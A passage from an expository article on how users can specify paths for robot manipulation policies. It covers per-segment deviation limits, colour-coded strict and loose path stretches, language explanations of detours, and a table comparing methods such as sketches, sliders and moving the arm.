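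The user could express this by giving each part of the line a maximum deviation, perhaps 6 pixels next to a vase and 60 over an empty table. With the 600-pixel focal length used earlier, 6 pixels corresponds to 1 cm at a distance of 1 m. But a pixel limit restricts only movement across the image. If the line crosses the vase in the image, a gripper that follows it exactly could pass safely in front of the vase or hit it, depending on the gripper's depth. A useful limit near a fragile object therefore has to include depth as well.

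The policy would also have to learn what the limit means. In RT-Trajectory's training data, software computes every line from the robot's motion, so the two always match and no example shows the difference between following a line strictly and loosely. GT-VLA's training on bent lines teaches the policy to tolerate errors, but doesn't indicate which parts of the line are reliable.

Colour could mark which stretches of a drawn path are strict and which are loose. *Topology-Informed Visual Prompting For Vision Language Action Policies* (Wu, Kumar and Berenson, 2026) uses one arrow colour when the arm must go around an obstacle and another when it should carry on with the task. Engineers could train a policy on lines with some stretches bent and coloured "loose", and others left accurate and coloured "strict". The policy could then learn to follow the strict stretches closely. Nobody has shown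 that this works for drawn paths, and even a well-trained policy might ignore the colour in an unfamiliar scene. A separate safety filter, like the one that stops a robot from carrying water over a laptop, would give firmer protection.

Users can also explain in words why a detour matters. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes a system in which a user demonstrates how to carry a coffee cup past a laptop and a person, then explains the motion in a sentence. A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer which features the user cares about. If the user says the cup should stay away from the laptop, the robot can keep avoiding the laptop when the laptop moves. The demonstrations are full 3D motions, so a drawn path would need depth before the model could make the same comparison.

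### The gaps that remain

The table compares the methods as the systems above use them.

| Method | What the user specifies | What it costs the user | What the system still fills in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height marks | Height at a few points | Estimating heights from a photograph | Heights between marks, by interpolation; wrist angle and force, by the policy |
| Two sketches | A route in three dimensions | A second camera and two matching drawings | Differences between the sketches, by a network; gripper actions, by trial and error; wrist angle, by a fixed rule |
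| Sliders and buttons | Wrist angle and gripper actions at chosen points | Setting up to three angles per point | Angles between points, by interpolation; depth, by a trained network |
| Moving the arm | Position and wrist angle in one situation | Time at the robot and resetting objects | Motion in other situations, by the policy; force, by the policy or controller |
| Redrawing | A different line | Learning the policy's habits | Everything the new line leaves open, by the policy |
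| Words and marks | An object, place, direction or type of grasp | Learning which commands work | Distances, exact angles and force, by the policy |

When the software interpolates values, it can show them before the arm moves. L2D2 already has a 3D model of the gripper. If the user could slide that model along the line, they would see the cup tilt past 7° within the first 5 cm and could add another level setting. The final policy may still depart from those angles, so the user would also need to check the motion it plans.
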